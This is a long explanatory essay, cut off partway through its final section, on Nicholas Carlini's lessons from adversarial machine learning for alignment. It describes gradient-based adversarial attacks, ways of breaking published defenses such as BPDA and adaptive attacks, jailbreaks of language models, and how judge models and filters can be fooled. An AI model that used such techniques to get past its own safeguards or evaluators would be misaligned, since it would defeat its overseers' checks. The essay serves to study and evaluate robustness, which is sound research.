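# Nicholas Carlini's lessons from a decade of broken adversarial-example defenses

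## What did Carlini tell alignment researchers in 2024?

On 21 July 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, gave a short talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. He warned them that a language model can look aligned when people ask it ordinary questions and still fail on questions chosen to make it fail. His own field had found the same problem in image classifiers and had made very little progress on it after ten years and some 9,000 papers.

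Carlini's example was OpenAI's GPT-4. It would refuse a plainly harmful question, but there were many ways to reword it and get an answer. Such a rewording is called a jailbreak, which is any input that gets a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

FAR.AI, a non-profit organization for AI safety research, hosted the event in Vienna just before the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its report, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), gives the attendance as 129. Carlini worked at Google DeepMind at the time; he announced his move to Anthropic the following March in *Career Update* (2025). He told the audience that he was probably among those in the room who knew least about alignment, and he proposed no method for achieving it. He came to describe what had happened to his own field, in case theirs was heading the same way.

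### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Carlini showed a photograph of a tabby cat that a state-of-the-art classifier labeled correctly, with 88% confidence. He then showed the same photograph with its pixels changed so slightly that a person can't see the difference. The classifier labeled this version guacamole, with 99% confidence.

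The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). For every network and image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues produced a near-identical image that the network misclassified. This was surprising because such networks could recognize objects in photographs they had never seen. Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on separate data, so the fault was not specific to one training run.

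Carlini said that mistaking a cat for guacamole does no harm. He was concerned about the gap between the average case, meaning how a model behaves on typical inputs, and the worst case, meaning how it behaves on the most damaging input an attacker may use. That gap can be enormous. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing that Carlini wrote with eight colleagues, an attacker can often reduce the accuracy of a classifier that beats people on ordinary inputs to that of random guessing, far below what the least informed person would manage.

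### How the attack works

A network's behavior depends on its parameters θ, the many numbers that training adjusts. Training needs a loss J, a single number that measures how wrong the network is on a given input x. At each step, the computer works out how J would change if each parameter moved a little, then moves all the parameters in the direction that lowers J. In symbols, θ becomes θ − α·∂J/∂θ, where α is a small step size.

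An attacker does the same calculation on the other variable, keeping the parameters fixed and changing the image to raise the loss, so x becomes x + α·∂J/∂x. This follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input raise the model's error fastest. After each step, the attacker trims the changes so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than the perturbation bound, ε, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an essay Carlini co-wrote, give 8/255 as a typical bound, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. They treat resistance to changes this small as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

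"If you can train your model, you can attack your model," Carlini told the workshop. He also said there is basically one way to make adversarial examples. That simplifies slightly, because Carlini's (2018) reading list for newcomers includes ZOO, an attack that doesn't need access to the model's internals. But ZOO estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, so it too follows the gradient.

In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, the computer scientist Anish Athalye carries out the cat-to-guacamole change on Inception v3, a standard image classifier. He uses a variant that aims for a chosen wrong label, so each step raises the probability of "guacamole" instead of just lowering that of "tabby cat". The bound is only 2/255. His program prints the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of guacamole, so the probability can be calculated from it.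 The classifier gives guacamole a probability of about 1.5% at the tenth step, 56% at the twentieth, 97% at the thirtieth, and just over 99% at the hundredth.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation for why such tiny changes add up to so much. We can check it by hand on a much simpler model, a linear classifier for color pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031.

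Changing one input by ε moves the score by about 0.00031, which is next to nothing. But the attacker knows the sign of every weight. So the attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one, and all 3,072 little shifts push the score the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Now suppose a tester changes every input by the same amount but picks the direction by tossing a coin. Most of the shifts cancel. The sum of n coin tosses typically strays from zero by about √n, and √3,072 is about 55, so the score moves by

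√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

where 0.017 is one standard deviation. If the picture started with a score of 0.5, the attack carries it to −0.46 and the label flips. The coin-tossing tester would need a result nearly 29 standard deviations out, and the chance of that on any one try is below one in 10¹⁷⁰. The tester could keep going for the lifetime of the universe and report a perfect record.

The attacker's advantage over the tester increases with image size, because the attacker's shift grows with the number of inputs, n, while the tester's grows only with √n. The attacker is therefore √n times as effective, which is about 55 times for an image with 3,072 inputs and about 518 times for Athalye's images, which have 268,203.

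Deep networks are not linear, so the example alone doesn't settle anything about them. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that real networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, and they tested this by taking a single step, of size ε in every pixel, along the sign of the gradient. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they used an ε of 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits readable, and the step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. It is less clear whether near-linearity is the whole explanation. Rando and colleagues write that the field has struggled to understand fully why the weakness exists, and theorists were still working on how general it is in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

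The lesson about random inputs carries over to real networks. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size brought it to 0%. Training on random noise barely helped. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it, their network still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial digits, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% without it. So passing a very large number of random tests shows that a model behaves well on average, but not how badly it could behave in the worst case.

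### Why this surprised a security researcher

Carlini came to machine learning from computer security, which has nothing like the gradient attack. A compiled C++ program has no loss function whose gradient could lead him to the bugs. He said people have to find them one by one, which makes it very hard to check whether a program has any.

The part about people is out of date. AI models now do some of the searching. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software, and MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) reports a flaw in widely used server firmware that an Anthropic model and Google both found. Carlini's contrast still holds, because there is still no gradient to follow through a compiled program. Without one, a bug can go unnoticed for years, as the firmware flaw did for eighteen.

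The situation should be far better with a classifier. The network must be differentiable to be trained, so anyone looking for failures can use its gradient. Evaluating a defense, meaning a change to a model or its inputs that is supposed to make such attacks fail, should be almost automatic. A researcher writes down the loss, follows the gradient within ε, and counts how many pictures the model still gets right. Carlini found this amazing when he first came across it. But researchers kept publishing defenses that did not work, and he wrote more papers breaking them.

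### Where the 9,000 papers come from

Carlini gave no source for the figure of 9,000 papers in his July 2024 talk, but he almost certainly took it from a list he kept himself. His 2018 reading guide links to an unfiltered list of all adversarial-example papers, which then had a little over 1,000 entries. In the abstract of an August 2019 talk, *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, he gave the same total and said it was growing by more than a paper a day. The list stopped in September 2025 at 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, where a research group using an automatic classifier had added another 2,806 by 1 September 2026. The figure of 9,000 is consistent with these totals and implies an average of more than four new papers a day over the five years before the talk.

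Carlini's list is "unfiltered", so it includes papers on attacks as well as defenses. The Waseda group trained its classifier on his entries, and the classifier now also selects papers on poisoned training data and jailbreaks, which are different problems from small changes to pixels. The count therefore covers a whole research area. When Carlini set 9,000 papers against "this one small problem", he made the effort on that problem sound larger than the list can show. His argument would still hold with fewer papers, because even if only a tenth of them had tried to make image classifiers robust, that would be 900 attempts at something a five-year-old can do.

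### The argument in order

Carlini had only a few minutes, and he moved through his argument quickly. In the order in which he gave them, the steps were:

1. It is fairly easy to make a language model look aligned on ordinary questions. What people want is a model that is aligned in the worst case.
2. Image classifiers have the same gap in a much simpler form. The goal is only to give the altered picture its original label, and the gradient supplies an automatic test.
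3. Researchers failed at it anyway. Carlini played a recording in which he broke a newly published defense by changing one character of code, and he added that even the best defenses had barely improved in four years.
4. Language models are harder, since nobody can write "never give harmful help" as a formula, and text does not allow the same smooth search. People will claim that their models are robust, and no one will be able to check.
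5. This matters even if nobody expects an attacker. If someone who is trying to make a model deceive its user cannot manage it, the model won't do so by accident either.
6. Alignment researchers should therefore choose problems that they can solve without having to solve adversarial examples first.

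## How did published defenses keep failing?

Most of the defenses that Carlini and his colleagues broke had never been tested well. Their designers ran attacks that couldn't find the adversarial examples, and took the attacks' failure as evidence that the defenses worked.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 researchers had tried many ways to get classifiers to label altered pictures correctly, with little success. Some tried instead to detect altered pictures and reject them, which looked easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated all of them.

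One defense added an "adversarial" label to a digit-recognition network and trained the network to assign it to attacked pictures. It caught 98.5% of altered MNIST digits when the attacker didn't know about the extra label. Carlini and Wagner then included the label when computing the gradient for their attack. This attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before. The defense did worse on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. Even when the attacker didn't know about the detector, it could catch 70% of the altered pictures only by also rejecting 40% of the ordinary ones.

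An adaptive attack is one designed against the defense being tested. Testing with anything weaker shows very little, because a real attacker will find out how the defense works. Carlini and Wagner had included an attacker unaware of the defense only to show that some detectors failed even then. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guide to testing, expresses regret that their paper did not make this explicit and asks people to stop citing it to justify testing only against unaware attackers.

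### Gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine were meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, and none came with a mathematical proof that it would. Seven relied on gradient masking, which hides or distorts the gradient so that standard attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist.

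The linear classifier from the previous section shows how this happens. It has 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each input by up to 8/255. Suppose someone defends it by first rounding every input to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to an input almost never changes its rounded value, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient therefore returns the original pictures unchanged, the classifier labels them as before, and the tester reports that the attack had no effect.

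In fact the rounding has done almost nothing. If the attacker raises an input by 8/255, or about 0.0314, there is a 31.4% chance that it crosses into the next tenth, and then its rounded value jumps by 0.1. (This assumes that the inputs are spread evenly between the tenths.) The average rise is still 0.0314. So an attacker who moves every input in the harmful direction shifts the score by about

3,072 × 0.01 × 0.314 × 0.1 ≈ 0.96

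which is the same as without the defense, give or take 0.03. A picture that started with a score of 0.5 still ends up near −0.46, with the wrong label.

The attacker only needs the sign of each weight, which is easy to get. The attack program applies the rounding when it computes the score but ignores it when it computes the gradient. Athalye and colleagues called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They also had ways around other kinds of masking. If a defense changes the picture at random, the gradient is different on every run, so the attacker averages it over many runs. If a defense passes the picture through a very long computation, the gradient can shrink to almost zero or become extremely large, so the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid that computation.

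With these techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. The four they tested on CIFAR-10 ended with a robust accuracy (the share of test images still classified correctly under attack) of between 0% and 9%. Because the study covered every defense of this type at one conference, nine in all, seven out of nine is about the best estimate of a failure rate available, though the sample is small.

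One of the two defenses without masked gradients, adversarial training, held up. In this method, developers attack the network while training it and teach it the right labels for the attacked pictures. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a bound of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that invalidated its inventors' claims.

### Thirteen more, after better testing

Researchers responded by testing their defenses with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defenses tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defenses from the leading machine-learning conferences and got past every one. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, counted three of the thirteen that had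 not been tested with an adaptive attack. In the other ten cases, researchers had tried to break their own defenses and failed.

ME-Net failed even though its authors had tested it fairly thoroughly. It discards a large random share of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. They attacked it with BPDA but didn't properly average over the randomness, and measured 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random draws at each step, accuracy fell to 15%. For a version of ME-Net combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, while adversarial training alone gives over 40% on the same kind of network. Adding ME-Net had made the network less robust, probably because the attack used in training was too weak for the network to learn much from it.

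Another defense, which used a separate detector for each class, looked so well tested that Tramèr and colleagues expected it to survive. The attack in the original paper was designed to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once. An attacker needs to fool only one, so most of the allowed change to the input was wasted. Targeting one detector at a time cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

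Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but Carlini later told the Vienna audience that the gradient lets a tester find a classifier's faults more or less automatically. I think the two statements are compatible only if "automatically" refers to the gradient-based search.

The computer does the searching, but these evaluations went wrong in the steps a person still has to do, which are choosing the loss and checking that the gradient is meaningful.

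The authors knew about gradient masking and argued at length that their results didn't come from it, which worried Carlini most. He blamed the difficulty of testing, a shortage of expert reviewers, and the incentives. Each big conference was receiving between 50 and 100 defense papers. Someone who has spent six months building a defense gains nothing by breaking it, since conferences rarely publish negative results. Few other people were checking either, and Carlini and his co-authors estimated in the 2019 guide that for every ten papers proposing defenses, only one set out to retest earlier ones.

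By May 2024, Carlini had broken over 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones, according to *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024). That total presumably includes the thirty described above (ten, seven and thirteen), so adding the figures together would count those defenses twice.

### Sabre

The post was about Sabre, the defense that Carlini would break again in his Vienna recording. Diallo and Patras (2024) presented *Sabre* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top conferences in computer security. The defense filters a picture to remove adversarial noise, then reconstructs it before passing it to the classifier. Diallo and Patras reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST under a strong attack with ε = 0.5. In another result, accuracy was 83% without an attack and 94% with one.

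In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) broke the Sabre defense by changing one line of code. Diallo and Patras had applied BPDA to Sabre's whole cleaning step. BPDA approximates the gradient of steps that have no usable one, but this step had a usable gradient, so the attack was relying on a poor approximation. When Carlini removed BPDA, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

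Diallo and Patras replied that their first release of the code had been incomplete, and they sent a second version. It contained a component that their paper didn't mention. They said they had left it out of the paper because space was limited and it wasn't fundamental to the method. Carlini answered that if Sabre was insecure without the component, the paper should have described it.

The new component was a rounding step. The line of code that Carlini reproduces rounds to whole numbers at ε = 0.3, the usual bound for MNIST, and to the nearest tenth at 8/255, as in the worked example above. This time the attack lacked BPDA, which it needed. Carlini applied BPDA to the rounding step, again by changing one line, and robust accuracy fell below the baseline.

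Diallo and Patras then said that this version was also incomplete and needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks asking for the details and asked the conference's program chairs for help. He got nothing he could test, so he published on 6 May. A third version arrived in late May with about 300 lines of changes. Carlini disabled one line during the attack, and accuracy was again 0%.

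The fourth version of the defense, shown in the Vienna recording, classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. When Carlini ran the authors' own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the subset he was using. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he showed that putting a minus sign in front of the gradient reduced accuracy to about 5%.

The minus sign works because the computed gradient pointed largely the wrong way, as the rise to 100% accuracy shows. If g is the true gradient and an attacker makes a small change δ to the picture, the loss changes by about g·δ, the sum of each pixel's gradient times its change. The attack chooses δ by following the gradient that the code computes. If that gradient were unrelated to g, most of the terms in the sum would cancel, as they did for the coin-tossing tester, and accuracy would hardly move. But accuracy rose, so the changes were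 lowering the loss, and the computed gradient must have pointed largely against g. Reversing it turns δ into −δ and g·δ into −g·δ, so the loss rises.

Diallo and Patras appear to have published no reply of their own, so their side of the exchange comes from Carlini.

### What a reader could have caught

Sabre reported 60% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5, which a proof of a few lines shows is impossible for any classifier. Readers could therefore tell that something was wrong without seeing the code.

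Every pixel value v lies between 0 and 1, so it is never more than 0.5 away from 0.5. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can therefore set every pixel of every picture to 0.5, which turns the whole test set into copies of one solid grey square. The classifier can no longer tell the pictures apart. Suppose it gives the grey square label k with probability pₖ, and a share qₖ of the test pictures really have label k. Its accuracy is then

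p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p₁₀q₁₀

and since the probabilities add up to 1, this can't be more than the largest qₖ. With ten equally common classes, that is 10%. (MNIST has slightly more ones than other digits, which raises the limit to just over 11%.) A better attack might exist, but it could only push accuracy lower. Carlini and his co-authors had already pointed out the grey picture in the 2019 guide, five years before the conference accepted Sabre.

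Sabre's accuracy rose from 83% to 94% under attack, which was another warning sign. An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, and Sabre's was at most 83% in that test. Diallo and Patras attributed the rise to Sabre removing noise from its inputs. Carlini replied that, in that case, leaving the inputs unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used.

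Sabre's results also fail other checks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. It tells testers to keep increasing ε until the attack succeeds on every picture, because an attack that never does is faulty. It recommends scoring each picture by the worst result from any attack, which would have ruled out the 94% if "change nothing" had counted as an attack. It also asks researchers to release the code they actually evaluated, and Diallo and Patras say their first release wasn't complete. Passing every check still wouldn't prove that a defense works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that some completely ineffective defenses would probably pass.

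The conference that accepted Sabre had also accepted a defense in 2023 with a reported attack success rate of only about 30% when attackers could change each pixel by up to 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 1 can already replace any picture with any other.

### Are these only the bad papers?

Carlini told the Vienna audience that people often object to this kind of evidence. They say that anyone can find weak papers and that a field should be judged on its best work. The objection has some force, since adversarial training did survive in 2018. Carlini replied by showing how little the best work had improved.

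Carlini measured this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from 2020 that runs without tuning for each defense. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank defenses. When AutoAttack came out, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had been rising steadily, and Carlini said that extending the line would have put it at around 90% by 2024. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best accuracy on the leaderboard was 71%, and raises it to 73.71%.

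That still seems to be the record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists their model in first place, and the 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the leaderboard all date from 2018 to 2024. The standstill may be partly because researchers have moved on to other problems and stopped submitting entries.

Even these figures can be too high, because AutoAttack is not adaptive. The leaderboard's organizers therefore invite outside researchers to attack the entries, as *RobustBench* explains. For example, an entry called MeanSparse adds an operation to an existing model for CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. It scored 44.78% under AutoAttack, about two points above the original model's 42.67%. Using BPDA lowered its score to 42.25%, according to RobustBench, which erased the improvement.

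Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether a shortage of computing power alone explained the plateau. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90%. Even with unlimited training data, reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. That is nearly a billion times what their record model had used, which was a little over 10²¹. They concluded that real progress would need better training methods and network designs.

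They also found a problem with the test itself. In a small study, they showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy under AutoAttack would also be about 90%. In roughly one picture in ten, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label, such as "horse", no longer fitted.

This weakens Carlini's remark that any five-year-old can solve the problem. At this bound, adults mislabel about one in ten pictures this small, so the best model is about 16 points short of human performance, not 26. Carlini acknowledged that the field may have made the problem too hard by giving the attacker full access to the model and a free choice of pixels. Bartoldson and colleagues think the attack rules should change so that an altered picture counts only if its original label is still right.

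## Why would safety claims about language models be harder to check?

Carlini gave the Vienna audience three reasons to expect that claims about language models would be harder to check than claims about image classifiers.

### Three differences from images

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier outputs the wrong label, which a program can check by comparing two labels. The task is so well defined that *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) could use published image defenses as a benchmark for AI agents, which have to break them on their own. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini asked what mathematical function would equal 1 whenever a language model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise, and said he didn't know how to write one.

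People who need a function that judges whether an answer is harmful end up using a crude one. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) counted an answer as toxic if it contained a chosen toxic word. One model swore at the user, said it was joking and offered to help, which counted as a successful attack. A word list would also miss harmful answers that were politely worded.

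Even a perfect function would not be enough if it only returned yes or no, because a search also needs a sign that it is getting closer. A thief opening a lock with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, needs at most 100 tries if each dial clicks at the right digit. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, the thief may need ten billion. An image classifier gives an attacker feedback like the clicks because it outputs probabilities. In Athalye's attack, the rising probability of "guacamole" showed that the search was getting closer. A language model's plain refusal doesn't show whether the attacker is making progress.

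The remaining difference is that language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A pixel can get slightly brighter, and the gradient predicts what that small change will do. But there is no word 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog", so swapping one token for another is always a jump, and the gradient is poor at predicting the effect of a jump. The rounding defense in the previous section also made its inputs discrete, but attackers could ignore the rounding because the tenths lie in order along a line, which tokens do not.

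In the 2023 study, Carlini and colleagues ran two automated text attacks on a chatbot called Vicuna, and the better one succeeded at most 8% of the time. They then attacked several models that also accept pictures by altering the picture, and succeeded every time. One of those models contained an unchanged copy of Vicuna. The text attacks therefore probably did poorly because their search for working prompts was weak, although the picture input may have added another weakness.

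### What a failed search proves

Researchers partly get around these problems by using a stand-in number that they can compute and that changes smoothly, such as the probability that the model's reply opens by agreeing to help. Carlini called such stand-ins "hacks" that sometimes work. He said that if a search fails to raise the number, some other way of asking might still get the answer.

The stand-in can overstate or understate the real failure. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that a model can begin by agreeing and then give a safe answer. A model that normally agrees in different words from the stand-in's will also look more robust than it is. They write that image researchers had managed to construct losses for which a lower value reliably meant a more successful attack.

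A failed search is stronger evidence of safety when the search usually finds failures that exist. Carlini and colleagues measured how often searches succeed on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using harmless tasks. Each task was to find an input that made the model produce a particular text, and they had already found at least one solution by brute force. The better automated search solved 11% of the tasks, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens.

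Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous failure, and runs a search that would find it 11% of the time. The search finds nothing. The chance that the failure is there anyway is

(0.5 × 0.89) / (0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47

so the developer's estimate has gone from 50% to 47%. With a search that found such failures 99% of the time, the same result would have brought the estimate down to 1%. The 11% comes from old searches on an old model, so it isn't a current figure. But a developer who doesn't know the success rate of the search can't tell which of these two situations applies.

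### Is text easier to defend?

Some people believe that text will be easier to defend than images because it is discrete. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, sent in a question after the talk asking how optimistic Carlini was about this. Carlini agreed that it might make defense a lot easier. He said an image classifier can take a million continuous numbers as input, while a prompt might be a thousand words long, with about 100,000 possible tokens for each word.

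Whether there are more possible prompts or more possible pictures depends on the size of the picture. A thousand tokens with 100,000 options each make 10^5,000 possible prompts. Athalye's cat photograph has 268,203 pixel values, and with a bound of 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, which makes about 10^330,000 possible pictures, far more than there are prompts. But a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 values, which gives about 10^3,780 possibilities, fewer than there are prompts. Researchers have spent years on those small pictures without solving the problem, so the number of possible inputs seems a poor guide to how hard defense will be.

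Carlini was more concerned about evaluation. He said text might be easier to solve, but he wouldn't be able to tell whether anyone had solved it. He could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language-model defense.

The two-day estimate seems to have been cautious. Carlini said in *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, that he had broken a recent defense from the IEEE security conference, evidently Sabre, in an hour or two. Image defenses fail in familiar ways, and he compares a new one with the many he has already broken until he recognizes the pattern. He described this as engineering rather than new science.

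### Harder to define, harder to solve

Rando, Carlini and colleagues develop the argument at length in an essay released in February 2025 as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They retitled it *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for ICML 2026. The new title is stronger than the abstract, where they warn only that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress".

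Safety claims about language models are harder to check partly because researchers have no agreed rule for which prompts count as attacks. Image researchers limit the attacker to changes no larger than ε, because replacing a cat with a dog and getting the label "dog" doesn't reveal a flaw in the classifier. A shared limit also lets them compare results on the same problem. Prompts have no natural limit of this kind, since a model should never give certain answers, however the user asks. But if every prompt is allowed, some attacks are trivial, such as pasting in a harmful text and asking the model to repeat it, which reveals no new weakness.

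Neighboring problems have changed in the same way. "Unlearning" used to mean making a model as if it had never seen one particular training example, and researchers found exact ways to do this. Developers now want a model to forget a whole subject, such as bioweapons, while keeping what it knows about biology and virology. It is hard even to say where knowledge about bioweapons stops and general knowledge of biology and virology starts.

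Vague problems are also harder to solve. Adversarial training works for images because developers can use the gradient to find strong attacks within ε and train on them. Language-model developers mostly train against attacks they already know. Rando and colleagues add that people still find better attacks than automated searches do, but they cite a 2024 study, and models have improved so much since then that this may no longer be true.

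### Language models as judges

A single test can produce thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, decide which answers are harmful. Rando and colleagues object that judges are less accurate than people and that attackers can fool them. Many judging systems also count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even a useless one. People aren't fully reliable either, since someone without the expertise can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

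A defense can also pass the test because it contains a filter very similar to the judge. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers, 200 of them harmful, and the developer's filter blocks 150 of the harmful ones. If the tester's judge detects only the same 150, it flags none of the 50 that get through. The tester then reports a 0% attack success rate, when the true rate is 5%. The reported rate would be 0% no matter how many harmful answers the filter missed, as long as the judge missed them too.

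Leo Schwinn of the Technical University of Munich and others compared judges with human labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). They attacked four openly available models and collected 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful. The human labelers found only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but this is the only reading that fits its description of the scores.) The researchers then tried four other judges on a selection that was half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining them didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same mistake.

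Judges would do better in ordinary use, because this sample left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify. It also left out harmful answers that the first judge had labeled harmless, so the study can't measure how many harmful answers judges miss.

The errors it did find make models look less safe than they are. On one model, the attack that had seemed the most successful turned out to be the least successful after correction. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts, and this favors attacks that make a lot of attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 500 harmless answers will produce at least one false alarm with a probability of

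1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

An attack's measured success rate also depends on which judge scores the answers. Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges on more than five million answers, and for some attacks the rates differed by up to 25 percentage points.

### Results that nobody can repeat

Carlini had Sabre's code, so he could break the defense by changing one line. But many leading language models are available only through a company's own service, and the company can change the model or add a filter in front of it without telling anyone. Rando and colleagues argue that this makes it nearly impossible to repeat a result or compare two defenses fairly. If an attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the model has become more robust or the company has just blocked that attack.

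Open models are easier to study, but small choices in the setup still affect the result. When Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one open model, it succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time, depending on which reasonable settings they chose. Test sets are also often small. If an attack works on 75 of 150 prompts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 58%.

### Twelve broken defenses

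In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that they had fully or substantially broken 12 published language-model defenses. They reported attack success rates above 90% for most of the defenses, although most had originally been published with rates near zero.

Those original figures reflected weak tests. According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers typically test language-model defenses with attacks that weren't designed for the defense being tested. Image researchers were making the same mistake in 2017 and had largely stopped by 2020.

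The result also qualifies Carlini's remark that nobody knows how to evaluate these defenses. Experts can show that a defense is broken, because a person can read the model's answers and confirm that they are harmful. But if the team's attacks had failed, nobody would have known whether the defenses were good or the attacks were too weak.

Current safety scores have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that checks whether refusals hold up under "common adversarial techniques" and whether models answer harmless questions, since a model could otherwise look safe by refusing everything. A good score is evidence that a model resists those common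 techniques, but much weaker evidence that it would resist an attack designed for it.

### Would simpler tests help?

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers work on narrower problems. They could test whether a model can be made to use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Or a developer could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives one particular hidden input. The tester would then know that a successful attack exists, and could recognize it without a judge.

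The hidden key would bring back a check from the 2019 guide, which is that an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. Automated searches over text often fail even with no limit, so failure no longer points to a mistake. With the hidden key it would again, although the search would still have to work with discrete tokens.

Schwinn and colleagues also suggest comparing attacks by how much they raise a measure that stands in for success, such as the probability that the model agrees to help. A month later, four of them co-wrote the paper by Beyer and colleagues, which calls such measures poor proxies for success. The two positions are compatible if researchers use these measures only to compare one search with another. Similarly, the hidden key would give a success rate for the search, the number missing from the developer's calculation above, but wouldn't show that any other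 model was safe. Even that rate might not apply to failures nobody planted, which could be easier or harder to find than a planted key.

Rando and colleagues also favor well-defined problems for scientific work. They argue that researchers who can't solve narrow problems have little hope of solving broad ones. But they still think it is worth demonstrating attacks on vaguer problems when the potential harm is clear.

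Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that narrow tests can create false confidence. Image defenses that hold up against small pixel changes can still fail when someone shifts the colors. With language models, people found some of the simplest successful rewordings after automated searches had missed them. Schwinn and colleagues therefore want researchers to use narrow tests alongside realistic ones.

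## Does the comparison with alignment hold?

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini argued that studying attacks is useful for alignment, even though alignment researchers worry mostly about models that go wrong with nobody attacking them. He said an attacker gives a good estimate of the worst case, so what a determined attacker can't bring about won't happen by chance either. That is true of a perfect attacker, but real attackers can miss failures that could still happen by chance.

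### The average and the maximum

Take the set of all inputs a model could receive. Let f(x) be the probability that the model fails on input x, p(x) the probability that x comes up in ordinary use, and M the highest value of f(x) anywhere in the set. The average failure rate is then

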